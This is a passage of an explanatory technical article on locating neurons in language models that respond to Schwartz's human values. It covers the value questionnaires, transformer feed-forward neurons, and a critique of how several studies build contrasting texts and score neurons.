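# Finding value-specific neurons in language models by contrasting activations on value questionnaire items

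## Schwartz's values, the questionnaires that measure them, and neurons in a language model

A value neuron is a single unit in a large language model that researchers have linked to a human value such as power, benevolence or tradition. To find value neurons, researchers usually run the model on two or more groups of texts, such as texts that express a value and texts that express its opposite. They record how each unit responds and keep the units whose responses differ most between the groups. The values mostly come from the theory of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, whose questionnaires psychologists have given to people around the world since the early 1990s.

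The main question is which units, if any, respond to one value and not to others. Researchers call a unit a "value neuron" when it meets their study's selection rule, but a unit can meet the rule without encoding the value. It may instead respond to words about money, a bossy tone, or something else nobody thought to check.

Here, an item is one statement or question written to express or measure a single value, and a questionnaire is a list of items. Much of the published work does not use questionnaire items to find the neurons. For example, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, searched with descriptions and everyday dilemmas that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote from the list of values behind one of Schwartz's questionnaires. They used a questionnaire's own items only afterwards, as one test of whether changing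 the neurons had shifted the values expressed by the model under study.

### Ten values on a circle

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He derives them from people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and the need for their groups to survive. Conformity, for example, comes from the need to restrain impulses that might hurt others, because smooth interaction and group life would not last long without that restraint.

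Schwartz's original theory has ten basic values, in four groups that he calls higher-order values. The table gives the goal behind each basic value and the number of items for it in two versions of his Portrait Values Questionnaire, the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-RR. The goals are condensed from Schwartz (2021), *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*.

| Higher-order value | Basic value | Goal | PVQ-40 items | PVQ-RR items |
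|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | 6 | 9 |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is in frequent contact with | 4 | 6 |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | 4 | 3 |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses likely to upset others or break norms | 4 | 6 |
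| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | 5 | 6 |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | 3 | 6 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success through demonstrated competence | 4 | 3 |
| Openness to change | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | 3 | 3 |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | 3 | 3 |
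| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4 | 6 |

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so self-direction at the bottom is next to universalism at the top. A value's place on the circle depends on which other values a person can pursue along with it. Tradition and conformity are neighbours because both motivate people to submit to outside expectations. Achievement and benevolence are far apart because pursuing personal success often gets in the way of helping others. The four groups thus form two opposed pairs, with self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence and openness to change opposite conservation. Schwartz counts hedonism under openness to change but says that it also shares elements of self-enhancement.

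The opposition is between motives, and it isn't logical negation. Benevolence is not the denial of power, and a person may care about neither.

Schwartz also treats the circle as a continuum, on which values blend into one another and researchers may draw as many or as few boundaries as is useful. If a model's internal organisation followed the theory, it would be unsurprising to find a neuron active on texts about both power and achievement, which are neighbours on the circle. A neuron active on both power and benevolence would be harder to explain as a value neuron of any kind. Requiring a neuron to respond to one value and not the others is therefore stricter than the theory implies for neighbouring values.

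### The questionnaires

The oldest instrument is the Schwartz Value Survey, or SVS (Su and colleagues write "Values Survey"). It has 57 items, each an abstract term with a short explanation. For example, "equality" belongs to universalism and "wealth" to power. Respondents first pick their most and least important values, then rate the rest on a scale from −1, "opposed to my values", to 7, "of supreme importance". Rating abstract terms is difficult, and according to Simón, Pérez-Testor and colleagues in *The Portrait Values Questionnaire* (2017), Schwartz and his co-workers found the survey unsuitable for adolescents and for people without Western schooling. They developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire for these groups.

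The PVQ puts people in the place of abstract terms. Each item sketches someone in a sentence or two, in a masculine or a feminine version, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. One power item in the 40-item version begins "It is important to him to be rich" and goes on to mention money and expensive things. The scale has six points, from 1 for "not like me at all" to 6 for "very much like me". (Schwartz's 2021 comparison of his instruments prints the lowest point as 0. Studies that report using the scale mostly number it from 1.)

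Carepatron's *Portrait Values Questionnaire (40-item ver)* reproduces the forty items and their scoring key, which confirms the split in the table: six items for universalism, five for security, three each for power, hedonism and stimulation, and four for each of the other five values. Simón and colleagues give the same numbers, except that they mistakenly list universalism twice and omit conformity. Grouped by higher-order value, there are 13 items for conservation, 10 each for openness to change and self-transcendence, and 7 for self-enhancement.

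Each value has only three to six items, and these cover quite different subjects. The four tradition items concern being content with what one has, religious belief, inherited customs and modesty. The security items range from avoiding illness to tidiness to stable government. A neuron that responds only to talk of religion would be active on one of the four tradition items and none of the power items, so on a simple count it would appear to lean towards tradition.

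Su and colleagues had another reason not to use the questionnaire items to search for neurons. They argue that a language model responds to an item like the one about being rich with a surface-level answer or a bare score, which doesn't reveal its underlying value orientation.

The revised questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, has 57 items, the same number as the SVS, so "the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire" could mean either. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues proposed a refined theory that divides the same circle into 19 narrower values, and the PVQ-RR measures each with three items. For example, power is split into control of resources and dominance over people, and self-direction into thought and action. Each item is now a single sentence, to avoid asking about two things at once. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric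 survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) quotes examples such as "It is important to him/her to have a good time", for hedonism. The table's last column groups the narrower values under the basic value that Schwartz lists beside them. It adds up to 51 rather than 57 because humility and face (keeping up one's public image), with three items each, have no corresponding basic value in his list.

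Scoring takes two steps. The researcher averages a respondent's ratings over the items for a value, then subtracts the respondent's average over all items:

s(v) = mean rating on the items for v − mean rating on all items

Psychologists conventionally centre value scores by subtracting each person's mean rating over the whole questionnaire, which removes a general habit of giving high or low ratings. If two people both average 4 on the power items, but one averages 5 over the whole questionnaire and the other averages 3, their centred power scores are −1 and +1. Borg and Bardi quote Schwartz's reason for centring, which is that trade-offs between values influence behaviour, so a measure should capture relative importance. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* follows the convention, but cites recent criticism of it and repeats its tests on uncentred scores as a check.

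Centring has an arithmetical side effect. In the PVQ-40 every item belongs to exactly one of the ten values, so if one multiplies each centred score by its number of items and adds up the results, the sum is always zero:

6·s(universalism) + 5·s(security) + … + 3·s(power) = 0

Under the scoring formula, one value's score can't rise unless another's falls. If a researcher changes a model's neurons and then finds that its PVQ-40 score for power has risen and its score for benevolence has fallen, the researcher has to determine how much of the fall is due to the formula alone.

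Schwartz reports that an analysis of people's item responses separated all ten basic values in 44% of 97 samples for the PVQ-40 and 80% of 90 samples for the PVQ-RR. If two neighbouring values are allowed to merge, the figures rise to 88% and 92%. Small samples explain part of the failure to separate values, since most had 150 to 300 respondents and separation usually improves above 500. Still, if human answers to the PVQ-40 often fail to separate the ten values, its forty items are an imprecise tool for finding ten distinct sets of neurons in a model.

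The wording of the items causes a further difficulty. Pellert and colleagues encountered it when they turned PVQ-RR items into embeddings, the vectors of numbers a model uses to represent text. Opposed values correlate negatively in human data, but they did not in the raw embeddings, because the items are worded so similarly that this obscured their differences in content. Pellert and colleagues therefore subtracted the average embedding of all the items from each one. This is the same arithmetic as Schwartz's centring, with each coordinate of the embedding taking the place of a respondent.

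After that step, the embeddings explained 55% of the variance in how similar the value dimensions are to one another in human data. So the meaning of the sentences already accounts for a fair part of the circle. A neuron that separates power items from benevolence items may then be tracking the topic of the sentence rather than any leaning of the model towards either value.

### What a neuron is

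The models in these studies are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part, usually called the feed-forward layer, then processes each token's vector on its own, and each part adds its result to the vector. In its textbook form, which Su and colleagues give, the feed-forward layer computes

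F(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

where x is the token's vector after attention, W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers fixed in training, and σ is a simple function applied to each number separately. One can write the same thing as a sum over neurons:

F(x) = Σₖ σ(aₖ · x) bₖ

Here aₖ is the k-th row of W₁ and bₖ is the k-th column of W₂. Su and colleagues define a neuron as one such pair together with its activation, σ(aₖ · x), and the same definition applies below. The input weights aₖ determine which vectors excite the neuron, since the product aₖ · x is large when x points in a similar direction to aₖ. The layer multiplies the output weights bₖ by the activation and adds the result to the token's vector, where it can affect every later layer and eventually the choice of the next word.

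ReLU, the oldest common choice of σ, turns any negative product into zero. The neuron is then either off or on, so we can count how often it is on. Its activation frequency is the share of texts, or of tokens, on which its activation is above zero. Much of the work on value neurons relies on this measure.

Llama models, the open models from Meta that many of these studies use, have a different feed-forward layer:

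F(x) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights, which produce two weighted sums. One sum passes through the smooth function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the result, called the gate, multiplies the other sum. SiLU is positive exactly when z is positive, so one can still count how often the gate is above zero. As z decreases below zero, SiLU falls to about −0.28 and then rises back towards zero, so a neuron that counts as inactive still contributes a little.

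The second factor causes more difficulty because it can have either sign. If the gate's input is 2 and the other factor is −1.5 for some token, the gated value is about 1.76 and the product is about −2.64. The neuron is active when measured at the gate, but would count as inactive when measured at the product, which is below zero and is the number that multiplies the output weights. Studies of Llama models therefore need to specify which value they used. The textbook formula can't express this distinction because it has only one σ and one set of input weights.

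Llama-3.1-8B, the main model Su and colleagues use and a common choice in other studies, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. Each neuron has one activation per token, so a text of a hundred tokens produces almost 46 million activations. Researchers try to use these activations to identify the few hundred or few thousand neurons related to a value such as benevolence.

Value-specific neurons may not exist. A model must represent far more features of text than a layer has neurons, and ordinary training doesn't reward it for giving each feature its own neuron. It can spread a feature over many neurons and use each neuron for many features, which works tolerably as long as few of those features occur together. A single neuron may therefore respond to legal prose, the names of rivers and a certain kind of apology. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A neuron may really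 be more active on benevolence texts but respond mostly to other features, and a model could represent benevolence quite well without any single neuron that stands out.

### From languages to personality to values

The search for value neurons grew out of work on easier cases, first languages and then personality traits. In 2024 Tianyi Tang and colleagues, in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron was active on text in each of several languages and selected those active mainly on one or a few. Switching these neurons on or off could shift the language in which a model answered. Later that year Jia Deng and colleagues, in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, found neurons for the Big Five personality traits by contrasting the opposite poles of a trait, such as extraversion and introversion. This was a bigger step than the similar method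 suggests, because deciding whether a text expresses extraversion takes more judgement than checking whether it is in French, and the texts for the two poles may also differ in length, mood or vocabulary. Studies of value neurons followed in 2025, including one by Su and colleagues, who cite both papers and contrast each of Schwartz's four higher-order values with a reversed version of itself.

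## What is compared: a value against its opposite, against other values, or against its absence

Su and colleagues look for neurons that respond differently to a value and to its opposite. Other researchers compare texts about one value with texts about every other value on a list, or answers that express a value with answers that don't. The comparison cancels out whatever the two sides share, but any remaining difference, even one unrelated to the value, can get a neuron selected.

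### Sensitive and specific neurons

A neuron is sensitive to a value if its activity differs between texts that express the value and texts that express its opposite. It is specific to the value if it is active on texts that express that value and much less active on texts that express other values. The invented figures below give the percentage of texts on which each of three neurons is active.

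| Neuron | Power | Reversed power | Benevolence | Reversed benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A researcher who contrasts power with its opposite will select neuron A as a power neuron, but will select it again when contrasting benevolence with its opposite, so it may respond to enthusiasm. Neuron B is active on any text about power, for or against, so contrasting power with its opposite misses it, while contrasting power with benevolence selects it. Neuron C is selected by both power contrasts, but it might still be responding to commands if the power texts contain more of them than the other three groups (opposed to power, for benevolence and opposed to benevolence).

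Contrasting a value with its opposite can show that a neuron is sensitive to that value, but calling the neuron specific to it requires a contrast with other values. Specificity is also relative to the values tested. A neuron that responds to only one of ten values may respond just as strongly to an eleventh, or to text unrelated to values, such as football reports.

### Opposites in a role: ValueInsight

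Su and colleagues call their method ValueLocate and its dataset ValueInsight. The dataset has 640 descriptions of people and 15,000 questions. To produce the descriptions, they gave GPT-4o the terms that the Schwartz Value Survey lists under a value, such as "obedience" and "politeness" for conservation, and asked it to describe someone who holds the value and someone who holds its antonyms. Each description had to address the reader as "you", be at least 50 words long and avoid the listed terms. They edited the first drafts by hand and gave them to GPT-4o as examples, and it then wrote 80 descriptions of each kind for each of the four higher-order values.

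The questions started from the same terms, combined with everyday topics such as family, the environment and the arts. GPT-4o wrote scenarios of at least 100 words in which someone faces a dilemma, and each asks what the reader thinks or would do. It then revised them to remove loaded words such as "honest". There are 300 questions per term. (The paper gives the number of terms as 57, but its appendix lists 50 different ones, and 50 × 300 is the stated total.)

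Su and colleagues give the model under study a description followed by a question. They prompt it to forget who it is, immerse itself in the value described, adopt the perspective, tone and attitude of someone who holds it, and answer in under 300 words. They then compare how often each neuron is active with the value's descriptions and with the reversed ones. They define the measured sequence as the description plus the question. Taken literally, this means they record activations only while the model processes the description and question, and its answer plays no part in selecting neurons.

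ValueInsight's reversed conservation comes from antonyms, whereas in Schwartz's theory the opposite of conservation is openness to change, a set of things people want. The antonym of a polite person is a rude one, who need not care about novelty or independence. Most of the antonyms are also less admirable than the values they reverse, such as selfish for helpful and deceitful for honest. A neuron that distinguishes good conduct from bad could therefore be mistaken for one specific to any of several of the four values. Contrasting conservation with openness to change would avoid this, since both sides would describe people with respectable aims.

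The four-way division also limits the result, because a neuron selected for self-enhancement might respond to power, achievement or pleasure, and the contrast can't separate them. The problem is worse for hedonism, which Su and colleagues list under both self-enhancement and openness to change. They acknowledge that the two dimensions are not fully independent.

### Matched pairs: ConVA

A contrast between opposites is cleaner if the two texts differ in nothing else. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to achieve this with ConVA, the method they present in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. ConVA looks for a direction in the model's token vectors rather than for single neurons, but researchers could also use its texts to search for neurons.

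Jin and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for 100 sentences that promote a value and 100 that resist it, then compared the 25 most frequent words in each set. For security, the two lists shared only three words. "Online", "digital" and "financial" were common in the sentences for security but absent from the top words of the sentences against it. The sentences for security had shifted from safety in general towards passwords and bank accounts, so a classifier trained on both sets could separate them by detecting computer-related words instead of the value.

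To remedy this, they had GPT-4o turn positive texts into negative ones. GPT-4o first wrote 25 positive texts for each of four prompts, which asked for either sentences or questions in either the first or third person. It then rewrote each of the 100 texts so that the character acts in the opposite way, keeping the grammar and setting as close to the original as possible. The rewritten text also had to justify the character's behaviour and not hint that it was wrong. In an invented example, one woman locks her doors at night so that her family can sleep safely, and another leaves them unlocked so that her family can come and go freely.

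With these pairs, the two lists for security shared 17 of 25 words, including "financial". Three people checked a sample of 200 texts and judged that 98%, 99% and 95% of them fit the value or its opposite. Steering also worked better with the resulting directions than with directions from the uncontrolled sentences.

The vocabulary of the value itself remains uncontrolled. "Safe", "secure" and "peace" are still among the frequent words on one side only, which seems hard to avoid. Jin and colleagues listed the words that each direction makes more likely in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The list for universalism includes "universal" several times, and the list for conformity includes "Uniform". The top word for security is "Installing", which suggests that the direction still carries some of the computing sense of "security". These directions seem to track the name of the value as well as its meaning.

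Even carefully matched pairs compare each value only with its own opposite. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) reports that steering with ConVA towards a value in one of Schwartz's four groups often increased values in several other groups, an effect called value leakage. This would be expected if the directions were sensitive but not specific, though it could have other causes, because adding a direction to a model's vectors changes a great deal at once. Jin and colleagues themselves found that the directions for some opposed values, such as security and self-direction, were similar. The prompts may be partly responsible. For all ten values, the positive texts show someone promoting something, and the prompt suggests a satisfying conclusion, while the negative texts show opposition and resistance. A direction or neuron that follows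 this difference would behave like neuron A in the table.

### One value against eleven: C-Voice

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Whispers of Values*, compare each value with the others. They use twelve values that they call Chinese Social Values, rather than Schwartz's. These include prosperity, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication and friendliness. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate their dataset, C-Voice, in stages, in Chinese and English.

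It first proposed conflicts in which something tempting competes with the value. For dedication, one conflict is between personal interests and social responsibilities. It then wrote first-person stories in which the narrator faces these conflicts, and gave each story two choices, one upholding the value and one violating it. Finally, it added a rationale explaining why upholding the value is the ethically sound choice. There are 6,000 such texts for each value, or 72,000 in all, and another 200 stories per value, without rationales, for testing.

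The model under study reads the story, both choices and the rationale. Hu and colleagues count how often each neuron is active on the tokens for each value and keep the neurons whose activity is concentrated on only a few of the twelve values. This tests specificity, which contrasting a value with its opposite can't do. It doesn't test sensitivity as defined above, because every text contains both the choice that upholds the value and the choice that violates it, and only the rationale takes a side. Neuron B, which is active whenever dedication is at issue, would pass whichever choice the rationale supports.

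Hu and colleagues also used only two conflicts per value, so the 6,000 texts for dedication vary less than their number suggests. If many of the stories take place in offices, a neuron that responds to office life will look specific to dedication, and another thousand stories about the same conflicts won't correct the mistake. Spreading the texts over more conflicts would help more than adding texts. So would reusing scenarios across values, for example by writing three versions of one office story, one each for dedication, integrity and friendliness.

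### Answers with and without the value

Another model wrote the texts in both datasets. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) instead had the model under study write them. They took 26,334 opening questions related to Schwartz's values from two large collections of real conversations with chatbots. The model answered the questions, and for each value GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into those that expressed it and those that did not. The difference between the average activations on the two groups gives a direction for the value, and Han and colleagues selected neurons whose output weights contribute to that direction.

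They did this for intrinsic expression, where the model received no instruction about values, and for prompted expression, where it received a profile stating which value it held. They drew each profile at random from 500 versions.

This contrast comes closest to isolating what a model does with a value rather than what it reads about. But lacking a value is not the same as opposing it, and answers that express the value may differ from those that don't in other ways. In an example from Jin and colleagues, someone asks whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of modern ones. The unsteered model replied that it depends and offered pros and cons, while the model steered towards tradition called such holidays a source of joy. Only the second answer expresses tradition, but it is also the only one that takes a side. A neuron for taking sides could therefore be mistaken for a neuron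 for tradition, then for power, then for benevolence, as each value is tested.

Topic is a problem in this comparison too. Comparing two answers to the same question, one with the value and one without, would hold topic constant. Han and colleagues instead average over all the questions and rely on their number and variety to remove what is peculiar to any of them. Averaging removes chance differences, but not a systematic link between topic and value. If questions about careers bring out achievement more often than questions about recipes do, careers will come up more often in the answers that express achievement, however many questions there are. In one model, the neurons that Han and colleagues tie to prompted expression of security tended to respond to words such as "warning" and "threat".

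### Using the questionnaire's own items

None of these four studies uses PVQ items to select neurons or directions. Han and colleagues, like Su and colleagues, use the PVQ only for testing, and the other two studies don't use it.

Su and colleagues object that models give the questionnaire items only surface-level answers. This is a fair objection to measuring a model's values by its answers, but a weaker one to using the items as contrast material, because the search for neurons needs activations, not answers. The objection also applies to their own procedure. A model that has just read a description of a greedy person and been told to become that person will give a greedy answer whatever its own leanings are, so the answer shows how the model portrays the value.

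There are better reasons to avoid the items. PVQ items describe only people who hold a value, so researchers who want a contrast with the opposite have to write the other half themselves. There are also very few items. The PVQ-40 has seven for self-enhancement, so if one counts the items on which a neuron is active, a single item changes its activation frequency by 14 percentage points. Su and colleagues select neurons at a difference of three points, so one mention of jewellery would be enough to get a neuron selected.

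Unlike generated texts, however, the items have been tested on people. *Value Portrait* (2025) shows why this matters. It sampled texts from ValueNet and FULCRA, two existing datasets that attach value labels to texts, and asked people how similar each text was to their own thoughts. If a text labelled "benevolence" expresses that value, people who hold it should rate the text as more similar to their thoughts than people who don't. Only 5% of the ValueNet texts and 10% of the FULCRA texts matched their labels in this way. The people who checked the ConVA pairs judged only whether a text fits the value, which is an easier test, so their near-unanimous approval doesn't show how the pairs would do on the harder one.

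In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) gave a model the 60 statements of the BFI-2, a standard questionnaire for the Big Five personality traits. They compared the 12 items for each trait with the 48 for the other four, which tests whether neurons are specific to one trait. Before each item, they told the model that it is a classifier and must name the trait. They recorded each neuron's activity at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and ranked the neurons by how well this activity separated the trait's items from the rest.

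The design shows that researchers can use questionnaire items in this way, but it limits what they can conclude about the neurons. The label names a trait and not one of its poles, so a statement about a quiet person and one about a talkative person both count as extraversion. The measurement is also taken just before the model writes the label, so a neuron may help produce the word "Extraversion" and have little to do with sociable people. Harada and Hamada state that they study how a model recognises these concepts, not how it behaves.

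### Four neurons that should fail

One way to compare the designs is to imagine neurons unrelated to values and ask which ones each design would select. The verdicts below are inferred from how the researchers built their texts, not measured.

| The neuron responds to | Su and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Possible, for self-enhancement | Unlikely | Likely, for prosperity | Likely, for power |
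| Negation | Likely, for the reversed values | Likely, for the opposing texts | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A warm tone | Likely, for self-transcendence | Likely, for benevolence | Likely, for friendliness | Likely, for benevolence |
| Role-play instructions | Unlikely | No such instructions | No such instructions | Likely for obeying them, in the prompted condition |

Money is the easiest confound to control. In a matched pair, the generous person and the greedy one both handle money, so it cancels out. In ValueInsight, it cancels out only if the portraits of people indifferent to wealth mention money as often as the portraits of people who want it. Comparing a value with other values does not control for money, because some values involve it more than others. PVQ items would have the same problem, because one of the only three power items is about being rich.

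The order reverses for negation. The quickest way to turn a sentence against a value is to add "not", "never" or "refuses", and an instruction to keep the grammar unchanged encourages this. A neuron that responds to such words would appear on the reversed side of every value, and Su and colleagues keep neurons that favour the reversed side as neurons for the opposite. Texts in C-Voice contain an upholding and a violating choice for all twelve values, so negation should be spread roughly evenly across them. Writers of matched pairs could fix the problem by putting the negation on the value's side half the time, as in "she would never leave the doors unlocked".

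No design in the table controls for tone. Kind people usually sound kind, and Su and colleagues even tell the model to adopt the tone of the person described. Separating tone from value would require two kinds of text that are not difficult to write: warm texts about power, such as one about a considerate boss who loves being in charge, and brusque texts about benevolence, such as one about a nurse who is short with everyone but stays late to help them.

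Role-play is the subtlest case. ValueInsight gives the same instruction before the value and its reverse, so a neuron that only detects the instruction is equally active in both and drops out of the comparison. This could fail if the model follows one instruction more fully than the other, as a model trained to be helpful might when asked to be selfish. In the prompted condition of Han and colleagues, every answer follows an instruction to hold a value, but the answers that express the value are largely those in which the model complied. A neuron that tracks compliance would then be more active on those answers for all ten values. Some evidence suggests that the prompted directions include a shared compliance component. When Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each value, the ten differences pointed in a similar direction, which also made the models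 more compliant with harmful requests.

### Understanding an item and endorsing it

A model can classify "It is important to him to be rich" as a statement about power without being inclined towards power, just as a psychologist can score a questionnaire without agreeing with it. Su and colleagues draw this distinction when they criticise earlier datasets for revealing a model's understanding of values rather than its orientation. Most of the contrasts above still concern understanding. C-Voice and the ConVA pairs give the model texts to read. Harada and Hamada use a classifier prompt that explicitly requires recognition, and the roles in ValueInsight require the model to understand a character well enough to imitate it.

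Recognizing a trait in a statement and expressing that trait may happen in different layers. Harada and Hamada trained simple classifiers to predict an item's trait from the model's internal vectors, and the classifiers did well from about a fifth of the way through the layers. Earlier studies of models acting out a personality had found the clearest signals in later layers. Harada and Hamada attribute the difference mainly to the task, since a model can classify a statement early, while answering in character may depend on later computation. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because the studies also used different texts and methods.

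Letting the model write its own answers, as Han and colleagues do without a value prompt, brings the contrast closer to endorsement. But averaging activations over the words of an answer can't distinguish a neuron that led the model to praise tradition from one that responds to praise of tradition already in the text, because a transformer's activations at a given token depend only on the tokens up to that point. If the model writes a paragraph praising tradition, and a researcher later feeds it the same paragraph after the same question, every neuron has the same activations both times.

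The better place to compare activations is the last token before the answer begins, when the model has read the question but written nothing. One could present PVQ items with the rating scale and compare activations at that token between items the model then rates "very much like me" and items it rates "not like me at all". None of the five studies does this. With 40 or 57 items, the experiment would be small and noisy, and it might still select a neuron that only helps to produce the word "very". But the model's own answers would define the two groups, whereas the existing contrasts mostly use the value that someone else wrote into the text.

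## How a neuron is scored

A contrast produces thousands of activations for each neuron, which researchers must reduce to one number to rank the neurons. Su and colleagues count how often a neuron is active. Others measure how much more strongly it responds to one group of texts than to another, and two studies of Schwartz's values score a neuron by its output weights, without recording when it fires. The same neuron can score high by one method and low by another.

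### Counting active prompts

For each prompt, Su and colleagues add up the neuron's activations over the T tokens:

m = Σᵢ σ(a · xᵢ), for i = 1, …, T

Here xᵢ is the vector of the i-th token and a stands for the neuron's input weights. If m is above zero, the neuron counts as active on that prompt. Its activation frequency over N prompts is

p = (number of prompts with m > 0) / N

They calculate this once with the value's descriptions, which gives p⁺, and once with the reversed descriptions, which gives p⁻. The difference score is

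δ = p⁺ − p⁻

Suppose a neuron's sum is positive on 530 of 1,000 conservation prompts and on 490 of 1,000 reversed ones. Then δ is 0.53 − 0.49 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, just above the 3 points that Su and colleagues require. If the two counts were swapped, Su and colleagues would select the neuron for the opposite of conservation.

The choice of σ determines what the sum measures. With ReLU, no activation is negative, so the sum is above zero if even one token activates the neuron. The prompts have at least 150 words, or roughly 200 tokens, so a neuron that fires on a random 2% of tokens would be active on 98% of prompts. If its rate doubled to 4% of tokens, its activation frequency would rise by less than two points, which is below the cut-off. A much rarer neuron would pass if its rate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% of tokens.

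The models in this study use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so activations can be negative. With SiLU, an input of −1 gives an activation of about −0.27. If a neuron has that activation on 199 tokens and an activation of 10 on one, the sum is about −44, and the neuron counts as inactive even though the prompt contains the word it responds to. The rule therefore favours neurons that are mildly active throughout a text over neurons that respond sharply to a few words.

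Zero is also an odd threshold for activation functions like SiLU. Under ReLU, it separates inactive neurons from active ones, but SiLU passes through zero smoothly. A neuron whose average activation is −0.01 on every reversed prompt and +0.01 on every positive one gets the highest possible difference score, 100 points, even though its output barely changes.

### What the formulas leave open

The formulas don't make clear whether the sum includes tokens that the model generates. Su and colleagues' definition of the measured sequence does not include the answer, but they also say that they calculate the activations while the model answers the questions.

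In their earlier search for personality neurons, Deng and colleagues use a very similar score and are explicit on this point. They count only generated tokens, and they count them one by one:

p = (number of generated tokens with σ(a · x) > 0) / (number of generated tokens)

They then subtract the frequency for one pole of a trait from the frequency for the other, as Su and colleagues do with values. Counting tokens avoids the problems with the sum, though long answers now carry more weight than short ones.

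The difference matters because Su and colleagues put the description before the question in their prompts, so a neuron responds to the description the same way whatever question follows. If the score counts only the input, the description's part of the sum can take at most 80 values on each side of a contrast, one per description, however many questions the researchers add.

The two scores seem to measure different things, since they select very different numbers of neurons. With a cut-off of 3 points, Su and colleagues select less than 0.4% of the neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Deng and colleagues use a stricter cut-off of 10 points and still find about 20,000 neurons per trait in Llama-3-8B, which is 4% of the neurons in a model of the same size. This difference would make sense if Su and colleagues summed over the input only, because both sides of their contrast share the role-play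 instruction and the questions, and these shared tokens would keep the sign of most sums the same. But personality may also affect more neurons than values do.

Su and colleagues also don't say whether they measure a neuron at the gate or at the product of the gate's output and the up projection. All four models they test have gated layers, but their formula is the textbook one for a layer without a gate. Deng and colleagues write out the gated layer and measure at the gate. Su and colleagues probably did the same, since the two scores are so alike.

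Su and colleagues' notation is loose elsewhere too. They use m both for the sum over tokens in the score and for the activation they change when they later edit a neuron. An edit has to apply to one token at a time, because the layer processes each token separately, so they may not have meant the sum literally. Code would settle all this, but the paper doesn't link to any, and its conference page (Findings of EMNLP, November 2025) lists only a PDF and a checklist.

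### An observed difference

Su and colleagues call their procedure "differential causal mediation analysis". Mediation analysis takes the effect of a cause on an outcome and works out how much of it passes through something in between. Here the cause would be the description, the outcome would be the value expressed in the answer, and the neuron would be in between. To measure the neuron's part, one runs the model on a reversed description but sets the neuron to the activation it had under the value's description:

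indirect effect = Y(reversed description, neuron set to its activation under the value) − Y(reversed description)

Y is some measure of how strongly the answer expresses the value. The difference score does not include Y, and calculating it does not involve setting any neuron's activation.

The score is evidence for the first of two causal links, from the descriptions to the neuron. The researchers choose the descriptions, so if a neuron is reliably more active with one kind than with the other, something about the descriptions causes the difference. The score doesn't measure the second link, from the neuron to the answer. A neuron might respond to the harsher vocabulary of the reversed descriptions while later layers don't use its output, and it could get the same score as a neuron that makes the model's answers selfish.

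Settling for the observed difference is reasonable because it takes far less compute. Setting neurons one at a time in Llama-3.1-8B would take 458,752 runs for every prompt, whereas one ordinary run gives the activations of all of them. Su and colleagues later edit selected neurons together, so a successful edit doesn't show that any particular neuron affects the answer.

### Strength, spread and order

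A difference score takes no account of how strongly a neuron responds. The simplest way to include this is to compare averages. Let m⁺ be a neuron's activation on a text for the value and m⁻ its activation on a text against it, with one number per text, such as the average over tokens or the activation at the last token. The difference in mean activation is

D = mean(m⁺) − mean(m⁻)

D depends on a neuron's scale, which is partly arbitrary. If we double the input weights that produce the second factor in a gated layer and halve the output weights, the model computes exactly what it did before, but the neuron's D, measured at the product, doubles.

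The standardised difference, known as Cohen's d, removes the scale by dividing by the typical spread within the groups:

d = D / s, where s = √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of m⁺ and m⁻, and the formula assumes groups of equal size. A d of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart.

In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use both measures to find neurons for the Big Five personality traits. They record the gated product at the last token of 1,000 pairs of texts per trait, and keep a neuron only if its absolute d is above 0.8 and its D is among the largest. In their view, d alone selects too many neurons, while D alone can select neurons whose differences are unreliable. They later steer the model by adding D to each selected neuron's activation, so a neuron with a high d but a tiny D would be of little use.

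Zheng and colleagues aren't quite right to describe their requirement on d as one of statistical significance, because d doesn't grow with the number of texts. With 1,000 texts on each side, a neuron with a d of only 0.1 would pass a conventional significance test, and their requirement is much stricter. They find about 700 neurons for each pole of a trait, compared with the more than 21,000 they count using Deng and colleagues' method. It's hard to tell how much of this reduction comes from the scores, since the cut-offs differ as well.

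One can also discard the size of the activations and keep only their order. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen text for the value activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen text against it, with ties counting as half:

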